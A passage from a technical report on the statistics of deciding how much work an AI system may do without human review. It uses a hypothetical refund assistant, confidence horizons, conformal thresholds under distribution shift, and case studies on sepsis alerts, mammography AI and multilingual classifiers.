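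For example, suppose the retailer is 90% confident that its assistant can never leak data, and has seen 7,000 clean replies. If a faulty assistant leaked often, the first two weeks would probably have exposed it. If it leaked extremely rarely, it would probably not leak in the next two weeks either. The worst case is in between, at about one leak in 9,700 replies. An assistant with that rate has a 48.7% chance of getting through 7,000 replies without a leak, so the chance of 7,000 more clean replies is at least

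$$\frac{0.9+0.1\times 0.487^2}{0.9+0.1\times 0.487}\approx 97.4\%$$

For the next 70,000 replies, or 20 weeks, the worst rate is about one in 28,000 and the result is about 92.7%. A more general theorem confirms both figures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that at the worst value of *q* the answer equals

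$$(1-q)^m\,\frac{r+m}{r}$$

This gives 2 × 0.487 for the shorter period and 11 × 0.0843 for the longer one, which match the results above.

The worst prior is different for the two periods, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for every question. A prior that looks pessimistic may even produce an optimistic forecast. Suppose the retailer assumed that, if the assistant is faulty, every leak rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A faulty assistant would then leak in half its replies on average. But after 7,000 clean replies, the retailer would calculate a 99.999% chance that the next 7,000 would also be clean, because nearly all the faulty assistants this prior allows for would have leaked already.

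### Expanding in stages

Bishop and colleagues define the "confidence horizon" as the amount of further operation that keeps the risk within an agreed limit. It depends on the prior and on how long the system has already operated safely. Their results show how confident an operator must be beforehand that the system never fails.

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
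|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the operator must start with practically the same confidence they want to end up with, because experience adds almost nothing to a claim about a period a hundred times as long. It adds far more to claims about short periods, so it makes sense to expand in stages.

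If the retailer accepts a 5% chance of a leak and has 90% prior confidence, its horizon is about 3.1 times its past operation. Two clean weeks then justify about 22,000 more replies, which takes six weeks at 500 a day or three weeks at 1,000 a day. Before each increase, the retailer should check that the replies it expects before its next review fit within the horizon.

Steady growth shortens the horizon in calendar time. If the daily volume rises from zero by the same amount each week, the total number of cases grows with the square of the time. For a horizon of *k* times past operation, Bishop and colleagues derive

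$$\text{further time}=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)\times\text{time so far}$$

With *k* = 3, eight safe weeks justify another eight weeks of growth, compared with 24 at a constant volume.

A sudden expansion can use up the horizon much faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles operate safely for two years, and the operator is confident enough for five times as much operation. That allows another ten years if the fleet stays at five vehicles, but only about ten months if the operator starts adding ten a month. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, and it then grows again as the larger fleet accumulates safe experience.

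### Does the prior hold up?

The method needs a defensible prior. If the retailer can't state any confidence that its assistant is safe, the worst case is a system that fails immediately, and no number of clean replies gives a useful guarantee. A weaker prior also gives a considerably weaker result. The table applies the theorems to 7,000 clean replies.

| What the retailer can state beforehand | Chance of no leak in the next 7,000 replies | In the next 70,000 |
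|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that it never leaks | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 90% confident that it leaks at most once in a million replies | 96.7% | 86.4% |
| 50% confident that it never leaks | 82.8% | 59.6% |

The middle row is often more realistic than the first, but its guarantee weakens as the assistant sends more replies. A small but real leak rate adds some risk at each stage, so a leak eventually becomes almost certain. If we are instead 90% confident that the assistant never leaks, the total risk over all future stages can't exceed 10%.

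Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing the prior on earlier products from the same development process, or on how many faults the verification methods usually catch. Both are difficult because nobody can be sure that an earlier product had no faults. Experts' estimates are also doubtful. People tend to judge probabilities well only when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, and experts in critical software rarely learn a product's true failure rate. Bishop and colleagues cite, as an example of misplaced trust, the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

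It would be very hard to defend a claim that a language model will never leak data. Bishop and colleagues likewise don't expect anyone to have good grounds for much confidence that a car's complex driving functions never fail. They have more hope for simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately, especially in controlled places such as factories and mines. The retailer could build access control that gives the assistant only the requesting customer's records. A leak would then require a fault in a small piece of ordinary software, and 90% confidence in that software might be reasonable. An instruction in the prompt not to reveal personal data would not justify the same confidence.

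### Are the later cases like the earlier ones?

The calculation also requires that someone would have noticed any failure. The retailer's software scanned every reply. An absence of complaints would not have been enough to show that no failures had occurred.

The cases must also be roughly independent. Salako and Muhammad tested this assumption in their 2026 study of driving software, using a model in which one outcome can affect the next. As failure-free operation continued, the worst-case confidence first rose, as it does for independent cases, but later fell towards zero. A long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy. For the retailer, 7,000 replies from two quiet weeks may be weaker evidence than the same number from seven separate pairs of days across the year.

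The simple calculation also requires the system and its conditions to stay the same. For cars that developers upgrade often, Bishop and colleagues expect it to apply only between upgrades. Replacing the refund assistant's model would likewise interrupt its clean record. But an organisation can sometimes still use the old evidence when conditions change.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. Dangerous conditions make up 14% of the winter situations and 9% of the summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter situations provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. More winter evidence adds less and less, because it can't remove the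 assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

That doubt can greatly increase the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles there to show that it is as safe as the average driver. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is far more than the first city required, because the assessor had a strong prior about the car's safety there but could say only that the second city was probably no worse. An organisation that can defend a direct prior for the new setting should therefore use it alongside the comparison with the old one.

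### After the first failure

After one leak, the operator can no longer argue that the assistant never leaks, however many clean replies came before it. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this appropriate for critical systems. The usual response is to take the product out of service and repair it, which creates a new product that needs its own prior. The operator can continue without a repair only by showing that the product didn't cause the failure, or that the fault is rare enough to accept.

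The last of these is difficult to show. An assistant that leaks once in a million replies might be acceptable, and it has about a 10% chance of leaking in its first 100,000. An assistant ten times worse has a 37% chance of not leaking in that period. The retailer therefore can't tell which assistant it has from either an early leak or a clean run. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the stage when a system has had one or two mishaps, too few for ordinary statistics.

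The conclusions the retailer can draw after a failure also depend on whether its logs record the type of failure. In Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study, a driving monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the total failure rate is extremely low. Recording the type of failure makes no difference to the assessor's conclusions while there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after one.

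In one comparison, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records only that a failure occurred, roughly 10 billion further correct decisions restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the log also records the type of failure, the assessor needs about 10 trillion. And if the assessor considers it possible that a safe monitor would never make that type of error, no amount of further evidence can restore confidence to 95%.

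The reason is that a low total failure rate is compatible with a safe monitor that almost never misses a danger. If the monitor then misses one, the miss is strong evidence that it isn't safe. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't draw this conclusion, so the result looks better than it should. The numbers come from worst-case priors and extreme safety targets, so they don't transfer to office work, but the reasoning does. The retailer already logs wrong payments and wrong refusals separately, and it should also log data leaks separately. If it can't recover the types of past failures, it can remain cautious by calculating its confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result, as Salako and Muhammad show.

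### Near misses and human overrides

Serious harm is so rare that organisations often count events that almost caused it. In aviation, investigators learn from near misses without waiting for a crash. Koopman and Wagner recommend the same for self-driving cars, starting with small pilots and tying each measure to a specific part of the argument that the car is safe. They argue that if near misses are much more common than accidents, finding and correcting the causes of near misses can build confidence faster than accidents occur. This is plausible, but they don't test it with data.

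A count of near misses measures risk only if there is a known link to harm:

$$\text{harm rate}=\text{near-miss rate}\times\text{chance that a near miss becomes harm}$$

For data leaks, a useful near miss would be a blocked attempt by the assistant to open another customer's record. A leak happens only if the assistant makes such an attempt and the access control fails to stop it. If attempts become ten times as common and the control is just as likely to fail on each, the risk is ten times as high. Edits to the assistant's clumsy wording may be more common, but they have no such connection to leaks.

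Human overrides are harder to interpret because they depend on the person as well as the system. In road tests, safety drivers take over when they think the car is in trouble, and companies report how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues warn against using these figures to measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car detects a danger that they avoid only by luck. As the car improves, drivers may also pay less attention or trust it too much.

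The same could happen in the retailer's review queue. Suppose the assistant proposes 20 payments a month to the wrong bank account and reviewers stop 95% of them. The table shows two reasons the number of overrides might later halve.

| | Wrong payments proposed | Share stopped | Overrides | Wrong payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| The assistant improves | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
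| Reviewers become careless | 20 | 47.5% | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The override rate is the same in the last two rows, but the harm is 21 times higher in the last one. To tell the two situations apart, the retailer could occasionally add test cases with known errors to the queue and measure how many the reviewers stop. It should not reward anyone for a low override rate, since reviewers could achieve one by approving everything.

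A falling trend doesn't guarantee that the latest version is safe either. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update can sharply increase the failure rate, and that a forecast based on earlier versions won't reflect the increase until failures start to appear. A rise in near misses is therefore a good reason to stop expanding and investigate, but a fall is weak evidence for removing human review.

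### Actions that should keep human approval

An action should still require human approval, whatever the confidence score, if a single mistake would cause harm that the organisation can't accept or undo and no separate safeguard reliably prevents it. These actions include the large refunds and account closures that the retailer already reserves for staff, sending personal data to anyone other than the customer concerned, and permanently deleting records. They also include any change to the assistant's own permissions or payment limits, because the retailer's confidence in the assistant's safety depends on those controls.

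Some actions also happen too rarely to build up a long enough error-free record. If the assistant proposes closing two customer accounts a day and the retailer wants 95% confidence that fewer than one closure in 1,000 is wrong, it needs 2,995 error-free cases. Collecting them would take about four years, and the assistant will probably change in that time.

While staff approve these actions, they can also record whether each of the assistant's proposals would have caused serious harm. This gives the retailer evidence without putting customers at risk. But the better way to reduce the number of approvals is usually to limit the damage a mistake can do, for example by delaying payments. Once staff can reliably cancel wrong payments in time, the retailer can treat them as ordinary errors and set a threshold for them from a few weeks of checked cases.

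## When the first weeks do not resemble what follows

A threshold set from a few weeks of checked cases keeps working only if later cases are similar. If they aren't, the refund assistant can exceed its tolerance even though nobody has changed the assistant.

### A change in the mix of requests

Staff checked 600 requests with scores of 0.90 or more and found 10 errors. Suppose 550 of these requests were routine, 50 came from customers in other countries, and each group had five errors.

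| Kind of request | Checked cases | Errors | Error rate | Share in the first weeks | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 550 | 5 | 0.9% | 92% | 70% |
| Cross-border | 50 | 5 | 10% | 8% | 30% |

The error rate in the first weeks was 1.7%. If the retailer then advertises abroad and cross-border requests grow to 30% of those above the threshold, it becomes

$$0.70\times 0.9\%+0.30\times 10\%\approx 3.6\%$$

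The overall error rate exceeds the 3% tolerance, although the assistant is as reliable as before on each kind of request. The rate crosses 3% once more than about 23% of requests are cross-border.

A change in the mix of requests may not show up in the confidence scores. In the earlier example, two confidence bands swapped sizes, which would have been visible in the logs. Here the two kinds of request may have similar scores, and if they do, coverage and average confidence stay the same.

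The 3.6% is also uncertain, because five errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 20%. The later error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.8% to 6.6%.

Checking more requests in the first weeks would not have prevented the problem. The table shows a hypothetical case in which staff checked more requests with the same mix and error rates.

| Checked cases above 0.90 | Errors | Upper confidence bound | Error rate after the mix changes |
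|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 6,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The larger samples only make the retailer more certain of a rate that no longer applies. They would help if the retailer recorded the two kinds of request separately, because 6,000 checks would include 500 cross-border requests, enough to predict the new rate fairly well.

### The assumption behind the bounds

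All the earlier bounds assume that the checked cases and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If someone shuffled the cases and removed the dates, nothing about a case would help the retailer guess whether it came from the first weeks or later.

Split conformal prediction shows where the proof needs this. To have staff see at least 90% of the assistant's errors, the retailer ranked the scores of its 80 known errors from lowest to highest and put the threshold just above the 73rd. If no scores tie, the chance that the next error goes to staff is

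$$\Pr\bigl(S_{\text{new}}\le S_{(73)}\bigr)=\Pr\bigl(\text{rank of }S_{\text{new}}\text{ among all 81}\le 73\bigr)=\frac{73}{81}\approx 90.1\%$$

The first step is always true because it only involves counting, but the second requires the new score to be equally likely to take any of the 81 places, which follows from exchangeability. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes the same step for thresholds set separately within groups.

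Suppose half of the later errors come from a new kind of request that the assistant gets wrong with a score of 0.97. These errors always rank above the 73rd, so staff never see them. Even if staff see the other half at the same rate as before, they see only about 45% of all errors.

The Clopper–Pearson bound requires a stronger assumption, that the cases are independent and share one error rate. If that holds, it gives an upper limit on the error rate for requests like the ones checked. The retailer has to justify separately the assumption that next month's requests will be similar.

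Some results show that when exchangeability fails, a guarantee can lose no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows this for conformal guarantees. In the refund example, the cross-border share grows by 21.7 percentage points, so the distance is also 21.7 points if nothing else changes. By the same reasoning, the error rate could rise from 1.7% to at most 23.4%. It actually rises to 3.6%, so the limit is correct but too loose to be useful. The distance is also impractical to estimate without knowing both distributions, so the paper looks for other ways to measure the loss using unlabelled data.

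*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more detailed limit on the possible loss. For each earlier case, it measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if that case were swapped with the new one. The limit is a weighted average of these changes, with weights that the user chooses. If older cases resemble the new ones less, giving more weight to recent cases lowers the limit.

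This result depends on the change in the scores, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this change is never larger than the change in the underlying data. Some changes in the data are therefore harmless. For example, if customers switch from email to a web form but the assistant's scores and errors follow the same pattern as before, the threshold still works.

### Why early cases differ

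There are several common reasons why the first weeks of a deployment may not be typical.

| Reason | Example for the refund assistant | Effect on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers or easy cases come first | Loyal customers opt in to the trial and make few disputed claims | The error rate looks too low |
| Season or month-end | Business customers send their claims in bulk on the last day of the month | A short period may miss these claims or include too many |
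| The share of true positives changes | Fraudulent claims become more common after launch | Wrong payments look too rare |
| New users are still learning | Customers leave out order numbers at first, then learn to include them | The error rate may look too high |
| Staff pay extra attention during launch | The launch team quickly obtains any missing photographs | The assistant later has to decide with less evidence |
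| Safety exclusions | Staff decide all claims above €500 during the trial | The baseline contains no information about these claims |

The threshold can also change later data itself, for example by affecting which cases staff see.

The effect of a changed share of true positives is easy to underestimate. Suppose the retailer has a separate fraud filter that passes 95% of honest claims and 20% of fraudulent ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, the share of fraud among the claims that pass is

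$$\frac{0.02\times 0.20}{0.02\times 0.20+0.98\times 0.95}\approx 0.4\%$$

If fraud rises to 10% of claims, the share rises more than fivefold, to 2.3%, even though the filter treats honest and fraudulent claims exactly as before.

Yu and colleagues' river data contain a large change of this kind. The water was above 18°C on 69.8% of the days used to train the classifier, all before 2011, but on only 54.3% of the days from 2011 to 2014 and 55.4% of those from 2015. The river itself may have changed less than this, because the study left out days without a temperature reading, and its training set includes only 1,086 of about 1,830 possible days. If the missing days were mostly cool, the early data would overstate how often the water was warm.

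The London breast-screening study largely avoided the volunteer problem by including women unless they opted out, which only 43 did. But Kelly and colleagues' live analysis still left out about 15% of the 10,878 cases, including those of women with breast implants or a non-standard set of images. These exclusions are reasonable if people continue to read those cases. If a hospital later lets the system read them too, there will be no evidence to support the threshold for that group.

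The London results also show why two weeks can be too short. The group of women who attended differed greatly from week to week, and cancer was more common after the team reset the thresholds than in the two weeks before. This may help explain why the reset only partly worked, although the study can't separate this effect from other causes.

### One threshold for many languages

A threshold can also be right for the early mix as a whole but wrong for many of the groups in it. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested this with two simple text classifiers. The first sorted news articles in 16 languages, nearly all African, into seven topics. The second labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. It was trained on 12 languages and tested on those plus two more, Oromo and Tigrinya.

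The system used a conformal threshold to determine which labels were plausible for each text. If only one label was plausible, the system assigned it. Otherwise, a person decided. The target was to include the right label among the plausible ones for 90% of texts.

A single threshold set from all the training languages met the target on average, with 90.2% for news and 90.1% for tweets. But the figure was only 77.5% for Somali news and 83.7% for Tigrinya news, compared with 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. When the system labelled a Somali article by itself, it was right 79.5% of the time. The threshold was too lenient for the hardest languages to classify because the languages with the most labelled examples and the most confident predictions had largely determined it.

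Vangala and Vangala then set a separate threshold for each language without retraining the classifiers. The result for every news language was between 89.1% and 91.0%, and automatic labels for Somali articles were right 94.4% of the time. The change gave people more work in the languages that had had poor results.

| Texts | Sent to a person with one threshold | Sent to a person with separate thresholds |
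|---|---|---|
| Somali news | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| All news | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| All tweets | 59.4% | 58.4% |
| Oromo tweets (not in training) | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| Tigrinya tweets (not in training) | 83.2% | 95.0% |

Total review rose by about half for news but fell slightly for tweets, because some languages had been getting more than they needed. An organisation that budgeted for the average would still need far more Somali reviewers than it expected.

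The Oromo result also shows a weakness in the target. With the single threshold, the system labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets automatically and was right on 33.8% of those, about the same as guessing among three labels. But wrong automatic labels made up only about 6% of all Oromo tweets, within the 10% that the study's guarantee allows. The guarantee limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all texts, including those that people handle, so it can hold even when 66% of the automatic labels are wrong.

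Vangala and Vangala consider 100 to 200 labels per language enough. Even with 20 labels, the average result across languages was 90.4%, but the standard deviation between random samples was about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for 100 labels and 2 for 200. With 100 labels, roughly one sample in six would therefore give a result below 87%. An organisation that needs 95% confidence in each language would need more labels or a stricter target.

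These results came from random splits of the data, which made the cases used for setting thresholds exchangeable with those used for testing. When thresholds were instead set on the benchmark's official development set and tested on its official test set, the result for tweets fell to 87.9%. For Moroccan Arabic it was 79.8%, even with its own threshold. Separate thresholds had corrected for differences between languages, but not for differences between the two official sets within the same language.

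### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals saw how quickly a stable baseline can stop applying. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day.

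| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

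For eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed at 9% or 10%, with around 10,000 patients a day. Despite this very steady baseline for a hospital group, the share had more than doubled three weeks after the first case.

Part of the increase came from a change in the mix of patients. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But losing healthier patients can't raise the number of alerts, which rose by 43% between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it. Staff had to deal with these extra alerts during an emergency, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

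Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, so the study doesn't show that the model became less accurate. Many of the additional patients with alerts may have been in danger. The threshold still stopped being practical, because it produced more alerts than staff could handle. Standard sepsis care, which is mostly designed for bacterial infections, might also have been wrong for many of the additional patients.

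### A software upgrade on the mammography machines

A change can also come from equipment that nobody thinks of as part of the AI system. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening AI that began to recall several times as many women after an upgrade changed how the mammography machines processed images, though people could hardly see the difference.

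The upgrade took place at a screening service in Scotland. The AI system scored the service's mammograms from 2016 to 2019 retrospectively, so its results did not affect any patients. At the vendor's original threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of women, while the service actually recalled 5.0%. A new threshold for the service lowered the system's recall rate, but the monthly figures then showed a sudden rise at each upgraded machine.

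| Machine software | AI recall rate, by month | First human reader's recall rate, by month |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 8.3% to 13.2% | 3.8% to 6.9% |
| New version | 23.8% to 38.6% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The AI system had not changed, so an organisation that logged only updates to the AI would have found no explanation for the rise. The human readers' results also showed no sign of a problem. The file format that caused most of the failure in the Toronto kidney trial was similarly hidden.

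Such changes are routine. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography systems in the UK from January 2023 to February 2024. They found seven models in use, with two to seven software versions per model. Image processing and X-ray dose settings also varied. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it shows how often a threshold might be at risk but does not measure how often one fails.

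The London study's older data contained a warning of such a change. On images from about 2016, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one model of machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model by the same manufacturer. The newer model had supplied only about 6% of the scans from the two, so the combined rate was 6.6%. If it had supplied all of them, the rate would have been 10.9%, not far from the 11.3% and 12.3% that the team later saw in live use. This calculation, the same as for cross-border refunds, can't show that the machines caused the later rise, because the thresholds, services and patients also differed.

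### Separate thresholds for known groups

If the retailer can identify the kind of request that causes the problem, it can give that kind its own threshold. Cross-border requests have a 10% error rate at confidence scores above 0.90, so they should all go to staff for now. The assistant then handles only routine requests on its own, and its error rate on those stays at about 0.9% however many cross-border requests arrive. If the retailer had planned this split before checking the labels, the upper confidence bound on the error rate for routine requests would be 1.9%.

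The change in mix now affects the workload instead of the error rate. Of the 300 requests a day that score at least 0.90, about 25 are cross-border at first, and reviewing them raises the daily total from 200 reviews to 225. When cross-border requests grow to 30%, staff have to review 290 requests a day. The retailer can see this increase in its logs without labels and has time to respond.

The Scottish service's mammograms needed separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. With both in place, the AI's recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. The vendor could set these thresholds only because the upgrade had already happened. It also had to obtain 35 more post-upgrade cancer cases because there were too few to set a stable threshold.

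This remedy therefore depends on knowing the groups and having enough labels for each. Vangala and Vangala's method also has to identify the language of every text, and language identification is less reliable for languages with little data. Later cases in a group can also differ from those used to set its threshold, as in the official sets of tweets.

### Reweighting the early cases

The retailer can also keep one threshold and adjust the early data to match the new mix. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each earlier case a weight proportional to the likelihood ratio, which compares how common such a case is now with how common it was then:

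$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability of }x\text{ in the later data}}{\text{probability of }x\text{ in the early data}}$$

For cross-border requests this is 0.30/0.083, or 3.6, and for routine ones it is 0.70/0.917, or 0.76. The weighted error rate is

$$\frac{5\times 3.6+5\times 0.76}{600}\approx 3.6\%$$

The retailer gets the right answer without checking any new requests. If it recalculates the error rate at each threshold this way, it can choose a threshold that suits the new mix.

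Reweighting makes the evidence less precise. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that it reduces the effective sample size and makes results more variable. A common rule of thumb for the effective size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the 600 checked requests have an effective sample size of about 372. If only five of the 600 had been cross-border, each would get a weight of 36 and the effective sample size would be about 53. The new estimate would then depend almost entirely on those five requests. If none had been cross-border, weighting could not make up for the missing evidence.

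The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and right answers doesn't. If the retailer introduces a new rule for customs fees, the assistant's old error rate on cross-border requests no longer applies, so the weighted result will be wrong.

In this example the retailer can calculate the weights by counting two kinds of request. Real requests differ in many ways, such as language, price, product and the customer's history, so the retailer would have to estimate the likelihood ratio with another model, which could add error.

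### Correcting for a changed base rate

Some methods estimate the new share of positive cases, such as fraudulent claims, from the system's outputs alone. They assume label shift, which means that fraudulent claims become more or less common, but fraudulent and legitimate claims each look the same as they did before.

The fraud filter stops 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. At a fraud rate of 2%, it stops 6.5% of all claims. If that figure rises to 12.5% and the filter still treats each kind of claim in the same way, the new fraud rate *π* follows from

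$$0.80\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)=0.125\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=10\%$$

But the filter would also stop 12.5% of claims if fraud had stayed at 2% and honest customers had started sending worse photographs, causing the filter to stop 11% of honest claims. The retailer can't tell from the number of stopped claims which explanation is right. If it assumes label shift when the photographs are the cause, it will wrongly conclude that fraud has risen.

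There is evidence that this kind of correction can do harm. A standard version made the thresholds worse in Guo and colleagues' tests of Jev. Li and colleagues tried a conformal method based on label shift on two models that predicted deaths among lung cancer patients. For one model, it sent every patient to review, which was safe but saved no work. For the other, it sent only 8% to review, and the patients it released without review included 84.5% of those who died.

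Knowing the new base rate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' study, the single threshold sent every patient to review until the team shifted one model's estimates so that their average matched the observed death rate. The threshold then released 39% of the patients who later died without review. Although the average was now right, some of these patients still had low estimates. The correction changed almost nothing for the other model. An organisation should therefore check which cases a correction releases from review before counting the saved reviews as a benefit.

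### Leaving a safety margin

The simplest response is to choose a threshold whose early error rate is well below the tolerance. The retailer's early error rate of 1.7% already leaves some margin below its 3% tolerance. In this example, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of cross-border requests adds about 0.9 points to the error rate, so the margin lasts until that share grows from 8% to 23%. Part of the margin also has to cover sampling error, since the upper confidence bound was already 2.8%.

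A margin is useful if the retailer can name the change it is meant to cover. If both error rates fall in proportion, the retailer needs a threshold with an early error rate of about 1.4% or less to stay within 3% when 30% of requests are cross-border. That rules out a threshold of 0.90, but 0.95, with an observed error rate of 1.0%, might pass.

No margin protects against every possible change. Even if the assistant had made no errors in the first weeks, it would exceed a 3% tolerance if just over 3% of later requests were of a new kind that it always got wrong. The retailer could guard against that only by reviewing nearly everything or by recognising the new requests when they arrive.

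### Sending unfamiliar cases to review

Yu and colleagues tested a rule meant to recognise new kinds of cases. It measures how far a day's weather and river measurements are from those in the training data. If that distance is greater than it was for 95% of the training days, the rule sets the estimated chance of error to at least 50%, which in the main scenario always sends the day to a person for review. The rule needs no labels from the new setting, so it can work from the first day.

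At ten other river stations, the rule flagged every day, so a person reviewed everything. This was sensible because the classifier was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days there. With perfect reviewers, reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. Chow's rule on plain confidence reviewed only 8% to 36% of days at these stations, because the classifier assigned high confidence to many of its wrong answers.

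The rule works as an alarm but can't replace a new threshold, because when it flags every case, it doesn't show which ones most need human review. In a test with reviewers who were right 95% of the time and could check only half the days, the average loss was equivalent to 1.77 reviews a day, compared with 1.87 with no review. An organisation in that position would have to collect labels at the new site before it could safely reduce review.

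A sensitive alarm also flags familiar cases. As Yu and colleagues made the rule stricter, the share of days it flagged on the original river rose from 1.2% to 16.6%, although the average cost rose only from 0.565 to 0.593.

For the refund assistant, such a rule could catch requests in a language absent from the first weeks. It would probably miss the growth in cross-border requests, because each one resembles requests already in the baseline and only their number has changed. To detect that growth, the retailer has to monitor the share of each kind of request as well as individual cases.

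It would also miss cases where the right answer has changed, such as when the returns period is extended but nobody updates the assistant's instructions. Weighting, base-rate corrections and unfamiliarity checks can't detect this from the inputs and scores alone, so staff have to keep checking a sample of new decisions against the current policy.

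## How the threshold changes the data that come after it

Checking a sample of new decisions can also reveal errors in the requests that the threshold exempts from review. Suppose the retailer goes live with a threshold of 0.95, the only one of its three candidates that met the 3% tolerance when the retailer divided the allowed risk among them. The assistant then decides 200 requests a day alone, and staff review the other 300. At the error rates from the first weeks, the assistant gets 40 of the 500 wrong. Staff can find 38 of those errors because they review the requests, but the other two take effect without review.

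### Missing labels above the threshold

If the error rate above 0.95 rises from 1% to 3%, the assistant makes six unreviewed errors a day instead of two. Staff still review 300 requests and find 38 errors, so their records show no change. The records may even show fewer errors as the assistant gets worse. If it starts giving a score of 0.97 to mistakes that used to score 0.90, those requests leave the review queue.

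The review queue provides evidence for lowering the threshold but no direct evidence for raising it. Staff review about 100 requests a day with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, so the retailer soon has a good estimate of the error rate in that band. If it then lowers the threshold to 0.90, it stops getting labels for that band too. A retailer that relies only on its queue will tend to keep lowering the threshold, with less and less evidence about the effect of doing so.

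*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the same problem in a US food-benefit programme, where AI flags cases that may contain payment errors. It compares reviewing only the flagged cases with a combined approach that also uses ordinary review to find errors in unflagged ones.

| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Jurisdictions reaching the target, flagged cases only | Jurisdictions reaching the target, combined review |
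|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Combined review with the weaker AI reached the target in more places than perfect flagging alone did. Even perfect flagging catches only the kinds of error that the AI can detect, and ordinary review can find others. These results are simulated, so they depend on the study's assumptions about how well each kind of review works.

### Auditing the unreviewed requests

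The retailer can recover the missing labels with an audit sample. Each day, software picks 5% of the requests that the assistant handled alone, or 10 of the 200, and a reviewer decides them blind. Over 30 days, reviewers check 300 requests and should find about 3 errors if the true error rate is 1%, or about 9 if it is 3%.

To estimate the assistant's overall error rate, the retailer has to count each audited request 20 times, as in a stratified sample. Over 30 days, staff find 1,140 errors in the 9,000 requests they review and 3 in the 300 they audit:

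$$\frac{1{,}140+20\times 3}{9{,}000+20\times 300}=\frac{1{,}200}{15{,}000}=8\%$$

The review queue alone would have given 12.7%.

At €4 a check, the audit costs €40 a day, compared with €800 for reviewing all 200 requests. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the four extra errors a day cost €400, at €100 each. A year of audits costs about as much as 37 days of these extra errors, so it pays for itself if it lets the retailer end one such rise that much sooner. The audit corrects few errors directly, since at a 1% error rate it finds one every ten days.

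The retailer can notice a rise sooner if it accepts more false alarms. The table shows the chance of an alarm in a month with 300 checks.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | True rate still 1% (false alarm) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 72% | 95% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 39% | 80% |
| 9 or more | 0.4% | 15% | 55% |

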